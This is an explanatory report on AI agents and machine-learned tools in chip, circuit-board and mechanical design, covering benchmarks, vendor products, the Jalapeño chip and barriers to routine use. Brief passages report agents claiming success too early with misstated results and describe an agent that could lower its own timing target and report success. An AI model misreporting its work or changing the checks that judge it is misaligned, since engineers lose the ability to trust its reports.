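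Designing a simple two-stage amplifier no longer seems very difficult for AI. In *AnaFlow* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro met all the hard requirements for one within ten rounds of full simulation. Voltage regulators are more difficult. *AgenticSizing* (2026) reports a 60% success rate on one, with an average of 83 iterations, while conventional optimisers found no design that met the requirements.

### Choosing the circuit itself

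Sizing cannot rescue an unsuitable topology, the pattern of devices and connections. A single-stage amplifier may never reach the required gain, whatever its dimensions.

One way to generate a topology is to treat it as a graph, with devices as nodes and connections as edges. *AnalogGenie* (2025) describes a model that builds such a graph step by step. The model needed feedback from expert designers to learn which circuits were electrically valid. *AnalogToBi* (2026) argues that AnalogGenie's circuit representation encourages memorisation. Other systems use language models that write the circuit as text. *LaMAGIC2* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shortened that text and improved how the model handles numerical targets, which raised the success rate by 34% over an earlier method when the tolerance was tight.

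*SAFTAC* (2026) points out that structure alone does not show whether a topology is good, because performance depends strongly on component sizes. Newer agents therefore choose both the topology and the sizes. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) tested such agents on 50 tasks from 17 chip designers, covering circuits such as amplifiers, voltage regulators and data converters. Agents had two hours per attempt and could run as many simulations as time allowed. Each circuit then had to pass all of its hidden checks, which numbered from 11 to 2,083.

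Claude Fable 5 passed in 78.0% of its attempts, at an average cost of about $32 per attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed in 68.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once in three attempts, but it solved only 18 all three times, while Fable 5 solved 32 all three times. An engineer using GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore gain a lot from running it several times and testing each result.

Across all 15 agent setups, 98% of the failed attempts produced a circuit that had no recorded rule violations but missed its electrical requirements. In one six-hour run, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a passing amplifier after about three hours, but kept editing and submitted a version with 318 microvolts of noise, above the limit of 300. It had no access to the hidden tests, so it had no indication that the earlier version passed.

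To test the choice of topology separately from sizing, the researchers gave some agents a suitable topology with the dimensions removed. Over six hours, this raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate from 59.3% to 78.0%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 0.7 percentage points, although Sol finished sooner. Stronger models can apparently find a workable topology themselves, at least for circuits of this size.

### Placing and wiring matched devices

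Many analog circuits depend on pairs of devices that behave identically. Suppose some property rises steadily from left to right across the chip, with values 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four neighbouring positions. If device A takes the first two and device B the last two, their totals are 3 and 7. If the designer splits both devices and arranges them as A, B, B, A, both totals are 5. The wires have to match too, and ordinary routing software does not match them.

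In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 design an 11-bit analog-to-digital converter in an open 130-nanometre process. The circuit compares a voltage with combinations of capacitors that double in size from one bit to the next. The agent received the structure, transistor proportions and floorplan pictures of an earlier design, but no layout file. It wrote programs to generate the circuit and layout, then repeatedly ran the design tools and revised the programs. A second AI agent supervised the work and recalculated the results.

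Before layout, the circuit's signal quality was 66.0 decibels (dB), or about 10.7 accurate bits. In the first simulation that included the wiring, it fell to 57.7 dB, or 9.3 bits. The agent removed one kind of parasitic effect at a time and traced the drop to the capacitors for the smaller bits. These were widely scattered, and their longer wires added unwanted capacitance that upset the ratios between bits. The agent moved them to the centre, with the capacitors for the largest bit around the outside. The final layout reached 63.7 dB, above the 60 dB target. The whole job took 18.9 hours without human intervention.

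The earlier design helped. An agent given only the specification and a prescribed procedure reached 62.0 dB, but it took 26.8 hours, needed help from a stronger model and used about 1.6 times the area. A third agent, given only the specification, missed the target despite four human hints. Yoshioka ran each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Agents also reported success too early. One reported 67.0 dB for the layout that achieved 57.7 dB, because its wiring extraction left out the coupling between signals. Another corrected the converter's output with information that a real chip would not have without calibration. Both layouts met the factory's geometric rules and matched their schematics. The supervising agent caught the errors only by checking the results separately.

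Results are lower across a wider range of tasks. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on taking 24 digital and nine analog designs from specification to layout. Only 35.2% of the final analog layouts passed every check, including simulation with parasitics. Better tools can help weak models in particular. In *ReLay* (2026), a small open model completed 5% of 43 layout tasks when it drew the shapes itself and 58% when it could use a library of reusable layout code.

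### Radio structures that look like QR codes

On a radio chip, as on a radio board, the shape of the metal is part of the circuit. A 60 GHz wave on a chip is about 2.5 mm long, so an extra 0.25 mm of track delays it by a tenth of a cycle. Engineers usually start with familiar shapes such as spirals and adjust them using slow electromagnetic simulations.

Inverse design starts with the desired behaviour and searches for a shape. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, developed such a method at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras:

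1. Software divides an area of the chip into small squares, each either metal or empty, and simulates many example patterns.
2. A neural network learns to predict each pattern's S-parameters, which describe how much of a wave entering at one connection leaves at another, and with what delay.
3. An evolutionary algorithm varies the patterns and keeps those with the best predictions.
4. Engineers check the winner with a full simulation, as with any neural surrogate.

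The researchers had several designs manufactured, and the circuits worked. A follow-up, *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, extended the approach to whole power amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz. According to Electronics For You, the group's manufactured circuits matched designs by experienced engineers and sometimes beat them. TechNews' *普林斯頓大學用 AI 設計射頻晶片，數月流程壓縮至 6 分鐘* (2026) reports that going from target to manufacturable layout now takes about six minutes. That cannot include the time to simulate the examples and train the networks. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the work, has said that the method also produces faulty designs, which people still have to correct.

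A group at the University of Southern California uses an algorithm without a neural network. It changes one small piece of metal at a time, runs a full simulation and keeps the change if the circuit improves (Gruet, 2026, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*). This takes days, while the earlier Princeton method took minutes, but it works across up to seven layers of metal instead of one. The researchers estimate that simulating enough examples to train a neural network on such designs would take decades. Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the group's chips, including power amplifiers with an efficiency above 30%. The researchers cannot yet explain why the patterns work, so an engineer would struggle to repair one by hand.

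Language-model agents have also begun to design radio circuits. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, with commercial tools and some human guidance, to design a transmitter for 240 to 251 GHz. In simulation, the transmitter delivers about 3 to 4 milliwatts and consumes 361 milliwatts.

### Will the manufactured chip match the simulation?

Transistors on some wafers turn out faster than on others, and supply voltage and temperature vary in use, so engineers simulate a circuit at several extremes, called corners. Testing every combination of three process speeds, three voltages and three temperatures takes 27 simulations per candidate design. This quickly uses up an agent's simulation budget, so *AnalogScout* (2026) stores earlier results for reuse. During its development, 15.5% of the agent's requests exactly repeated an earlier design.

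Corners do not cover mismatch, the random difference between neighbouring devices. Mismatch shrinks with the square root of device area, so halving it takes devices four times as large, which are usually slower. Suppose a 10-bit converter has 1,023 equal capacitors, each with a random error of about 1%. At the middle of its range, 512 capacitors switch on and the other 511 switch off. The typical combined error is 1% × √1,023, or about a third of the converter's smallest step. With errors of 3%, the combined error is almost a whole step, and the converter may skip numbers. Engineers estimate the effect of mismatch with Monte Carlo simulation, which tests hundreds of randomly varied copies of the circuit.

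Yoshioka tested the converter at slow and fast process corners but left out mismatch and electrical noise, so a real chip would probably score below 63.7 dB. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* includes mismatch in at least one task but does not go beyond the schematic. Neither of these studies measured a manufactured chip, nor did Xu and colleagues.

AI has a better record so far with the radio structures, probably because their behaviour depends mainly on the shape of the metal, which factories control well and electromagnetic simulation predicts accurately. Amplifiers and converters depend much more on transistors and matched devices. For the storeroom sensor, an engineer could let an agent draft the amplifier and its layout, but would still have to run the mismatch tests and measure a first batch of chips before ordering thousands.

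## What do engineers and companies use routinely today?

Chip companies routinely use machine-learned optimisers, and a few have put AI-improved circuits into manufactured chips. Vendors offer language-model agents for chips and circuit boards, but many of the customers they name are still evaluating them. In mechanical CAD, most AI features on sale help with sketches, drawings and questions about the software. Many of the newest products have been announced but are not yet available.

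### Optimisers in finished chips

The best evidence of routine use comes from software released before ChatGPT. Synopsys' DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus, which search for better settings for layout tools, came out in 2020 and 2021. Synopsys reported 100 commercial tape-outs with DSO.ai by February 2023, and Cadence reported more than 1,000 with Cerebrus by 2025.

These are the vendors' own counts. A chip may be counted even if the optimiser tuned only one of its blocks, and the totals do not show how much the chips improved. But a failed tape-out can cost millions of dollars, so companies are unlikely to keep using optimisers whose results they do not trust. Engineers still choose the goals, write the RTL and approve the layout.

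### How much did AI contribute to Jalapeño?

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, is a prominent example of language models contributing to commercial hardware. It runs trained AI models but does not train new ones. OpenAI (2026) and Broadcom unveiled it in June and said it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. They believe no advanced high-performance custom chip has been developed faster.

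OpenAI gave more detail in August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It said that AI helped the team explore different implementations, shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and optimised the chip's arithmetic circuits to fit more computing power on the chip without delaying it.

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a longer timeline, in which design work began in mid-2024 and the team took about 16 months from its first hires to the tape-out in November 2025. Both accounts can be true. If OpenAI's nine months ended with the same tape-out, they began around February 2025, and the team may have spent the roughly seven months before that hiring people and choosing an architecture. Choosing an architecture is also design work, however, so 16 months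 is the fairer figure for a company estimating how long its own first chip would take.

Broadcom did a large part of the work, contributing the silicon implementation and networking technology, while another partner, Celestica, worked on the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom brought expertise in connectivity and other areas. In June, OpenAI made a more modest claim than the headline figure, saying that its models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process".

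The June and August announcements leave out how much of the work the models did, how many engineers worked on the chip and how long the project would have taken without AI. There is also no version of Jalapeño designed without AI to compare it with. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as a sign that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team.

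OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had cut the area of two types of arithmetic circuit, the matrix engine by 10% and the units that apply one operation to many numbers at once by 8%. The new blocks were also faster and used less power than the first versions, though OpenAI did not specify the exact conditions. If these blocks filled 40% of the chip, the changes would free between 3% and 4% of its total area. That is a useful gain on a large and expensive chip, but the AI assistance improved circuits that engineers had already designed.

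On three publicly available models, OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt from the finished chip, Jalapeño, as from the systems it chose for comparison, which used NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips a fairer comparison because these use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Against Rubin, Jalapeño still led in output per megawatt and roughly tied in output per dollar. These results show that the design is good, but not how much the AI models contributed to it and how much the engineers did.

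The models that helped before November 2025 were older than OpenAI's current best models, so the project probably understates what current models could do. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware.

Jalapeño is not yet in wide use. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying it for production and planned to start deploying it by the end of the year. A revised version was already in the factory, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output in late 2027.

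### Small circuits at Google and NVIDIA

In a similar but smaller example, Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its agent AlphaEvolve had improved an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication by removing unnecessary bits from the Verilog code. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. If a value never exceeds 1,000, for example, ten bits are enough to store it, so a 16-bit register has six more than it needs. Google's engineers checked that the new circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming TPU.

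AlphaEvolve's edit added little to the final chip because Google's conventional synthesis software also found the same improvement on its own. But AlphaEvolve made the change earlier, in code that engineers could read and check, so it showed that a language model can safely edit a production circuit.

NVIDIA's best-known example is PrefixRL, which uses reinforcement learning rather than a language model to design adders and similar circuits. In 2022, the company announced that its Hopper chips contained nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by PrefixRL. An instance is one copy of a circuit, so the number of different designs may be much lower. One of PrefixRL's 64-bit adders was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a leading EDA tool.

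NVIDIA's engineers have also had an internal language model, ChipNeMo, since 2023. It answers questions, writes short scripts for EDA tools and summarises bug reports, which puts it on the first rung of the automation ladder. In 2026, NVIDIA described how it speeds up the design of its next chips, and wrote mainly about a faster processor, Vera, which ran selected simulation and verification jobs up to 1.5 times as fast. Faster computers also shorten design work, so when a company reports faster projects, AI agents may be only part of the reason.

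### What "Level 5" means

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three largest EDA companies, all introduced long-running agents in 2026. Cadence made the boldest claim, presenting ChipStack at the Computex trade fair in June as the first fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, with "Level 5" autonomy.

Cadence's *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) describes ChipStack, an AI agent that takes a short instruction from an engineer, then plans the verification, writes testbenches, runs simulations and formal proofs, and corrects faults in the RTL. The agent refers important design decisions to the engineers, who also give the final approval.

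Cadence's Level 5 covers one stage of chip design, with people still responsible for the result, whereas a Level 5 car needs no driver on any road. This puts it on the second rung of the ladder of automation, or close to the third if engineers rarely have to correct anything. ChipStack also did less than "virtual engineer" suggests, since it handled verification and debugging. In September, Cadence announced a separate agent that would extend it to writing high-quality RTL.

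Synopsys has its own scale from L1 to L5, which it compares with the levels for driver assistance in *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows*. Burke (2026) writes in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* that hardware engineers regard such levels as marketing until someone proves them.

Synopsys' main agent also works on verification. It breaks the specification into goals, gives them to more specialised agents and continues until the tests cover enough of the design. Synopsys (2026) demonstrated it in July, along with an agent that sets up simulations of how electronic devices cool. In September, the company presented a wider range of agents and a platform called Autopilot to coordinate them, as reported in Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*.

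Two days later, Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate Synopsys' tools directly. Engineers will give it a goal, and it will run the tools, read the results, change the design and return a checked version for review. OpenAI will license the tools and the companies will share the revenue, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*.

Siemens emphasises checking more than autonomy. Its Fuse agent coordinates tools from RTL to circuit boards, and newer versions check each decision with conventional simulation software before continuing. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* gives library characterisation as an example. A logic gate's speed changes with voltage and temperature, and layout tools need a table of these delays for every gate. Characterising 500 types of gate under 27 combinations of conditions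 requires 13,500 sets of simulations.

In Siemens' example, the engineer asks for all of this, adds "I am going to bed" and tells the agent to resolve any problems itself. The job suits an agent well because it is long and repetitive, simulation can check every answer, and very few decisions about what the chip should do are involved.

### Who can use these agents?

The table gives the latest status in the companies' announcements and their own figures for the benefit.

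| Product | Work | Access | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence ChipStack | Verification and debugging | First version in early access since February 2026; Level 5 version planned for early access in the second half of 2026 | Verification over 40 times faster |
| Cadence RTL agent | Writing and revising RTL | Selected customers, planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 | 24% less area, 18% less power |
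| Cadence InnoStack | Physical design | Socionext deploying it; expanded version planned for selected customers in the fourth quarter | Up to 5 times the productivity, expected |
| Synopsys Autopilot and its agents | Verification, layout, analog design and simulation | General availability planned by the end of 2026 | Verification up to 50 times faster |
| Siemens Fuse agent | Chips and circuit boards | Launched in March 2026 | Characterisation over 10 times faster |
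| Cadence AuraStack | Circuit boards and chip packages | Available in October 2026 | Selected work 5 times faster at Nokia |

Several of these dates were still in the future when the companies last gave them. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reported in late September that Synopsys was aiming for the end of the year. A month later, Downing (2026), in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, reported that selected customers would get early access in the fourth quarter to the models Cadence has trained to run its agents. These customers would be able to run the models on their own computers and train them further on their own designs.

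Cadence's announcements name several customers at different stages of adopting its AI tools. Qualcomm was evaluating ChipStack when Cadence launched it in February. Honda was testing the RTL agent in September, according to Design & Reuse's *Cadence Expands ChipStack AI Super Agent with a New Agent*. The chip company Socionext has gone further and is introducing InnoStack in its production design environment. However, in Design & Reuse's *Cadence Introduces Maestro, a Domain-Specialized AI Model Portfolio*, Socionext's chief operating officer says only that the company expects a productivity gain. Silicon Labs, which makes low-power chips, reports that one of ChipStack's debugging tools has already helped its engineers find the causes of faults faster, but gives no figure.

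NVIDIA is the most prominent customer. Silicon Semiconductor's *Cadence unveils Autonomous Virtual Engineer for chip design* reports that NVIDIA's engineers will each use ChipStack to run hundreds of simulations. NVIDIA also supplies AI models or other software for the agents of all three EDA companies, so it benefits from their success and is not an independent source.

### How to read the vendors' figures

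Cadence's figure of 40 times refers to a verification cycle that usually takes five weeks and ChipStack can finish in less than a day. A fortieth of 35 days is 21 hours, so the figure seems to compare calendar time. People work about eight hours a day and wait for one another, while an agent can run all night, so ChipStack may save a smaller share of engineers' working hours. A company in a hurry also values the calendar time.

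Synopsys describes its baseline only as traditional verification without its agents. It does not identify the chip, the size of the team or the team's tools. Its claim of 20% more coverage is also ambiguous. If the tests covered 75% of a design before, they may now cover 90% (a fifth more) or 95% (20 percentage points more).

AMD is evaluating a debugging agent that Synopsys developed with Microsoft. Early results show that it shortens debugging by 25 to 40%, according to Burke, which makes debugging about 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. Debugging is a different task from full verification, but for everyday work on a large, unfinished chip, a gain of this size is easier to believe than Synopsys's figure of 50 times. Burke, whose firm does paid work for many technology companies, is waiting for Synopsys to support that figure with named customers and audited baselines.

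Cadence compares its RTL agent's code with a general-purpose AI model's code on area and power. The comparison shows that access to EDA tools improves the model's code, but not whether the code is better than an engineer's, which Honda would need to know before using it in a car.

### Circuit boards

To design circuit boards, engineers still routinely use schematic editors, rules checks and, for parts of a layout, conventional routers. Quilter and Flux offer AI tools that anyone can try, and in Project Speedrun, Quilter's software laid out most of a working computer.

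Cadence's AuraStack is the broadest of the new products. It coordinates agents that draw schematics, place and route components, and simulate signals, heat and mechanical stress. Design & Reuse's *Cadence Introduces AuraStack AI Super Agent* gives two figures for it, 15 times the productivity and half the time to market. Together they suggest how much of a project the agents affect. If one part of the work becomes 15 times as fast and the whole project takes half as long, that part must originally have taken about 54% of the time:

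1 − 0.54 + 0.54 / 15 ≈ 0.5

The remaining 46%, which could include choosing requirements, building prototypes and testing them, takes as long as before. Even infinitely fast agents could then shorten the project by only about another 4% of its original length.

Nokia is the clearest case of a company adopting the software. It is deploying AuraStack on its own premises, which keeps its designs inside the company. Design & Reuse's *Cadence AI Super Agents Enable Nokia to Accelerate Electronic System Design* reports that important design and analysis work now takes a fifth as long as before. But Nokia installed AuraStack together with a Cadence supercomputer that speeds up simulations, and the announcement does not separate their effects. It also does not mention a product that Nokia has finished with the new system.

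### Mechanical CAD

Mechanical engineers can now find AI functions in the main CAD programs. The established vendors have mostly added help with individual steps:

- **Autodesk** Fusion suggests constraints and dimensions for sketches and prepares drawings from 3D models. It also contains the generative design software that NASA used for its brackets.
- **Dassault Systèmes'** SOLIDWORKS can generate drawings, recognise screws and similar parts and fit them into an assembly. Its assistant, AURA, answers questions.
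- **Siemens** NX predicts which command an engineer will want next, and has a chat assistant.
- **PTC's** Onshape has an AI adviser that explains how to use the program. Its other CAD program, Creo, includes generative design.
- **Zoo**, a younger company, offers Text-to-CAD, which turns a written request into a part and the code that builds it.

Suggesting constraints shows both the value and the limits of this help. A rectangle has four corners with two coordinates each, so a sketch of one needs eight independent conditions to fix it completely. Making two sides horizontal and two vertical gives four conditions, setting the width and height gives two more, and fixing one corner gives the last two. Software can add all eight in a moment and confirm that nothing can still move.

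A hole in the rectangle is harder for the software to handle, because it has to choose between keeping the hole centred and fixing its distance from one edge. Only the engineer knows whether the hole has to line up with the middle of the lid or with a sensor on the board underneath, so someone has to review even a complete set of suggestions.

Text-to-CAD comes closer to designing a part because it produces the geometry itself. In September 2025, Autodesk announced a similar family of "neural CAD" models that generate editable geometry from a request. However, language-model tools that create whole parts have no usage figures comparable to the tape-out counts for chips.

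### What surveys of engineers measure

Surveys could fill this gap, but they often ask managers about benefits instead of asking engineers what they have released. The simulation company SimScale commissioned a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders for *The State of Engineering AI 2025*. Of these, 93% expected AI to raise productivity and 30% expected very high gains, but only 3% said they had already achieved gains that large.

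SimScale sells AI simulation software, so it has an interest in showing that companies are falling behind. That makes the 3% figure somewhat more credible than the 93%, but the 3% also depends on what each manager considers a very high gain, and it would exclude companies with modest but real savings.

The result also does not measure how often AI creates part of a product. Using AI every day could mean asking a chatbot to explain error messages, or having an agent draw brackets and sending them to the factory after a quick check. A useful survey would ask engineers how many AI-made parts, boards or blocks of RTL they had released in the past year, and how much of each they had to redo.

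## What stands between a demonstration and routine use?

Engineers cannot yet hand most hardware projects to AI because errors are expensive, checks miss some of them, and design files leave out much of what the product has to do. Better AI models should make fewer errors and ask better questions. But fabricating a chip will still take much longer than changing software, and manufacturers will still be legally responsible for their products.

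Data on AI use is better for chip verification than for most other parts of hardware design. In 2026, Siemens EDA, the chip-design software business of Siemens, and the Wilson Research Group surveyed 604 people about their most important current project. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% used AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their verification work. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure covers much more than language models. The main barriers, which did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust.

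### What an error costs

A factory transfers a chip's design to silicon through masks, which work like stencils, and most changes to a finished design require new ones. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a full set costs more than $30 million in a 2-nanometre process. Older processes are much cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes between 90 and 45 nanometres, more than $1 million at 28 and around $40 million at 3. The 3-nanometre figure is higher than the newer estimate for 2 nanometres, so both are rough.

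Masks are a small part of the cost of developing an expensive chip. Krishna and colleagues put the whole cost at over $400 million, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* quotes Moshe Preil of Zeiss as calling a mask set costing $10 million to $20 million "just a tax" on such a project. Masks can be a much larger share of the cost of a cheap product. If the storeroom sensor's chip needs a $300,000 mask set, that adds $600 to the cost of each sensor in a run of 500, or $3 in a run of 100,000. An interview in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* explains that many companies stay with cheaper processes such as 28 nanometres for this kind of reason.

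The delay from a respin, in which the factory has to make a corrected version of the chip, can cost more than the masks. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala write that three months can mean billions of dollars for companies racing to sell AI chips (*The EDA Primer*, 2026). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has said that "re-spins get you fired" (Nenni, *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*, 2026). An engineer who could lose their job over a respin has little reason to send an agent's layout to the factory unchecked to save two weeks.

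Respins are nevertheless normal. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who worked on chips said their first silicon was a success, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure had historically been around 30% before falling to 24%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

A change in who answered the survey may explain part of the long decline. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that Siemens EDA recruited participants from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024. The last two surveys used the same method, but the 5% represents only about 16 of 320 people, and many of them worked on processors and AI accelerators. Harry Foster, the study's lead author at Siemens EDA, warns against naming a single cause. The most advanced chips were too few to explain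 the earlier fall to 14%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*.

A respin also doesn't necessarily mean the first chip was useless. Wong and colleagues explain that most teams plan time for several versions. Some corrections change only a few metal layers, while others require a full new mask set.

These figures also support using AI. If experienced teams rarely succeed the first time, an agent does not have to be perfect to match them, and it can run tests all night. That argument is reasonable, but nobody has manufactured enough agent-designed chips to compare their success rate with that of human-designed chips.

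### Data that companies keep private

Engineers designing a chip for a particular factory need its process design kit, which contains the transistor models, cell libraries and geometric rules. Wong and colleagues report that chip factories release commercial kits only under confidentiality agreements. The largest customers get access years before production starts, while universities may wait many years for a limited version. The few open kits, such as SkyWater's for its 130-nanometre process, cover technology about 20 years old.

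Public training data therefore contains little about the newest processes. Even a leaked kit would soon be outdated, because factories revise the rules repeatedly before production. A company's own archive contains much more. The definition and tests of one large chip can fill several petabytes (millions of gigabytes), but competitors cannot train a model on them.

The archive also lacks many of the reasons behind a design. The wall of the sensor's case might be 2.4 mm thick because a thinner one cracked in a drop test three years ago, but the CAD file would contain only the thickness. Wong and colleagues describe how design companies use lessons from earlier chips to decide which tests matter most, and engineers take much of that knowledge with them when they retire.

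Companies can get around part of this problem by running a model on their own computers and giving it access to their archive. Not every task needs a large archive. Advice and scripts from senior engineers were enough to make one model much better at writing layout scripts. Artificial examples can also help, as they did for routing circuit boards. A start-up with no archive and no senior engineers will find this harder, however good its AI model is.

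### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Most tests give an AI system everything it needs in one request. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that real work often involves long exchanges to find out what the client wants. They examined three benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that high scores would mean professionals delegating and checking more work, but not losing their jobs.

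Even a short technical request can have several meanings. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer in every clock cycle, an acceptable average during bursts of traffic, or a limit on delay. An agent can choose the wrong meaning, write tests for it and pass them all.

Wang also describes a repair that looks correct but can lose data. One block sends data to another, and an item moves only in a cycle when the sender signals "valid" and the receiver signals "ready". The ready signal arrives too late in the clock cycle, so an agent stores it in a register and delivers it one cycle later. The circuit now meets its timing target. But when the receiver stops accepting data, the change in the ready signal reaches the sender a cycle late, and the sender sends another item. The circuit loses that item unless the agent has also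 added somewhere to store it. A test with a receiver that is always ready will not reveal the fault.

Larger products have the same problem between teams. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail in use even though their blocks are correct, their tests reach their coverage goals and their software starts in emulation. Some of the interactions that cause these failures, such as those between firmware and power saving, span different teams or are not documented until engineers switch on the first chip.

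A good agent could ask about the customer's needs before it designs anything. For the storeroom sensor, it might ask whether workers wash the room with a hose, and choose a sealed case if they do. Future models should be much better at this. Some needs will still appear only when a customer handles a prototype and finds, for example, that the lid is hard to open with gloves on.

### Tolerances, suppliers and assembly

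CAD models usually show every part at its intended size, but manufactured parts vary. Suppose the sensor's case leaves 6.9 mm for a circuit board 1.6 mm thick (±0.16 mm) and a battery holder 5.0 mm high (±0.2 mm). The model shows a gap of 0.3 mm. If both parts come out at their upper limits, they need 6.96 mm and the lid doesn't close, even though each part is within tolerance.

An agent can easily add up the tolerances if it has them. It cannot calculate where next month's parts will fall within those limits, because that depends on the supplier's machines and materials. A replacement part can also meet the same electrical specification but be half a millimetre taller. During assembly, a worker may have no room for a screwdriver, or glue may spread onto a contact.

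Engineers find many of these faults in trial builds of hundreds of units. A factory could send its measurements straight to an agent, which could adjust the drawings for the next build. That would shorten the analysis, but someone would still have to make and measure the first batch.

### Certification and legal responsibility

The main international standard for the functional safety of car electronics, ISO 26262, shows how a safety rule can apply to an AI design tool. It is not itself a law, but carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it. Part 8 of the standard covers the software that engineers use for safety-related work. Engineers have to answer two questions about each tool:

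1. Could a fault in the tool introduce an error into the product, or let an existing error go undetected?
2. If so, how confident are they that another step will prevent or detect the error?

If the answer to the first question is no, or they have high confidence in the other step, the tool belongs to the lowest of three classes and needs no qualification. Otherwise, the company needs evidence that the tool is suitable, such as test results or a documented history of successful use.

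If an agent lays out a chip for a car's brakes and established software independently checks the timing, the manufacturing rules and the match with the netlist, the company could argue that the agent belongs in the lowest class. An agent that writes both the chip's logic and the only tests for it would need much more evidence. That evidence applies to a particular version and use, so a company that replaced its AI model every few months would have to keep reviewing the evidence.

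Under European Union product liability rules that date back to 1985, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The manufacturer therefore can't defend itself by saying that an AI designed the product. It could try to recover the money from the AI company, but success would depend on their contract and on what caused the defect.

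Companies must also decide who has authority inside the project. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* lists unsettled questions, including who may override a tool's verdict, accept a remaining risk or authorise an irreversible step such as tape-out.

Engineers already approve chips with millions of gates that nobody has inspected individually. They trust logic synthesis partly because of equivalence checking, which Wong and colleagues note is repeated after every major transformation. AI agents could earn similar trust where an equally strong check exists.

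### How errors compound

A hardware project passes work from one stage to the next. Suppose it has ten hand-offs and each is correct 95% of the time. If failures are independent and nobody catches them, the whole project succeeds with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

The share of projects that succeed depends on whether failures are independent. Up to 95% could succeed if all the failures fell on the same few difficult projects, but only 50% would if no two fell on the same project.

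Checks change the result much more. Suppose each check catches a fraction c of the errors, never rejects correct work and sends faulty work back until something passes. If each repair is as reliable as the first attempt, the chance that a hand-off is correct becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − c)).

| Errors that each check catches | One hand-off correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 60% |
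| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 99% |

A designer of modest ability can therefore produce reliable work if the checks are excellent, but checks that good are hard to get. A testbench may run every line of a design without checking that the output is correct, and an AI judge of freelance work accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

Checks are weakest when they rely on the same mistake as the design. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* examined 63 systems that start from a request or document in ordinary language. Of these, 52 reported check results, but only two received a separate reference, such as an existing testbench or a trusted model of the correct behaviour. Wang warns that running the same flawed check through several AI models does not multiply confidence, because the models may share training data or misread the same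 specification.

One system in the survey shows how an error can pass unnoticed from one design tool to the next. LLM4SDC writes timing constraints, which specify for layout software how fast each signal must travel. Its syntax was almost always correct, but it scored only 0.67 for accuracy on false paths, which are routes that timing analysis can ignore. If it marks a real path as false, later software will not check that path's speed, and the timing report may show no problems.

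Wang recommends that agents not be allowed to change the tests, timing targets or approval rules that determine whether their work passes. Otherwise, an agent that cannot reach 1 GHz could lower the target to 900 MHz and report success. The agent could still propose a different target, but a person would have to approve it as a change to the requirements. This restriction takes little effort to add and does not require a better AI model.

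### Why a faster step need not mean a faster product

Quilter's software made the layout of a computer about 11 times as fast as a quoted manual job, if only the cleanup counts as human work. Suppose layout normally takes 30% of a project and everything else stays the same:

1 / (0.70 + 0.30 / 11) ≈ 1.4

The whole project becomes about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant layout would raise this only to 1.43.

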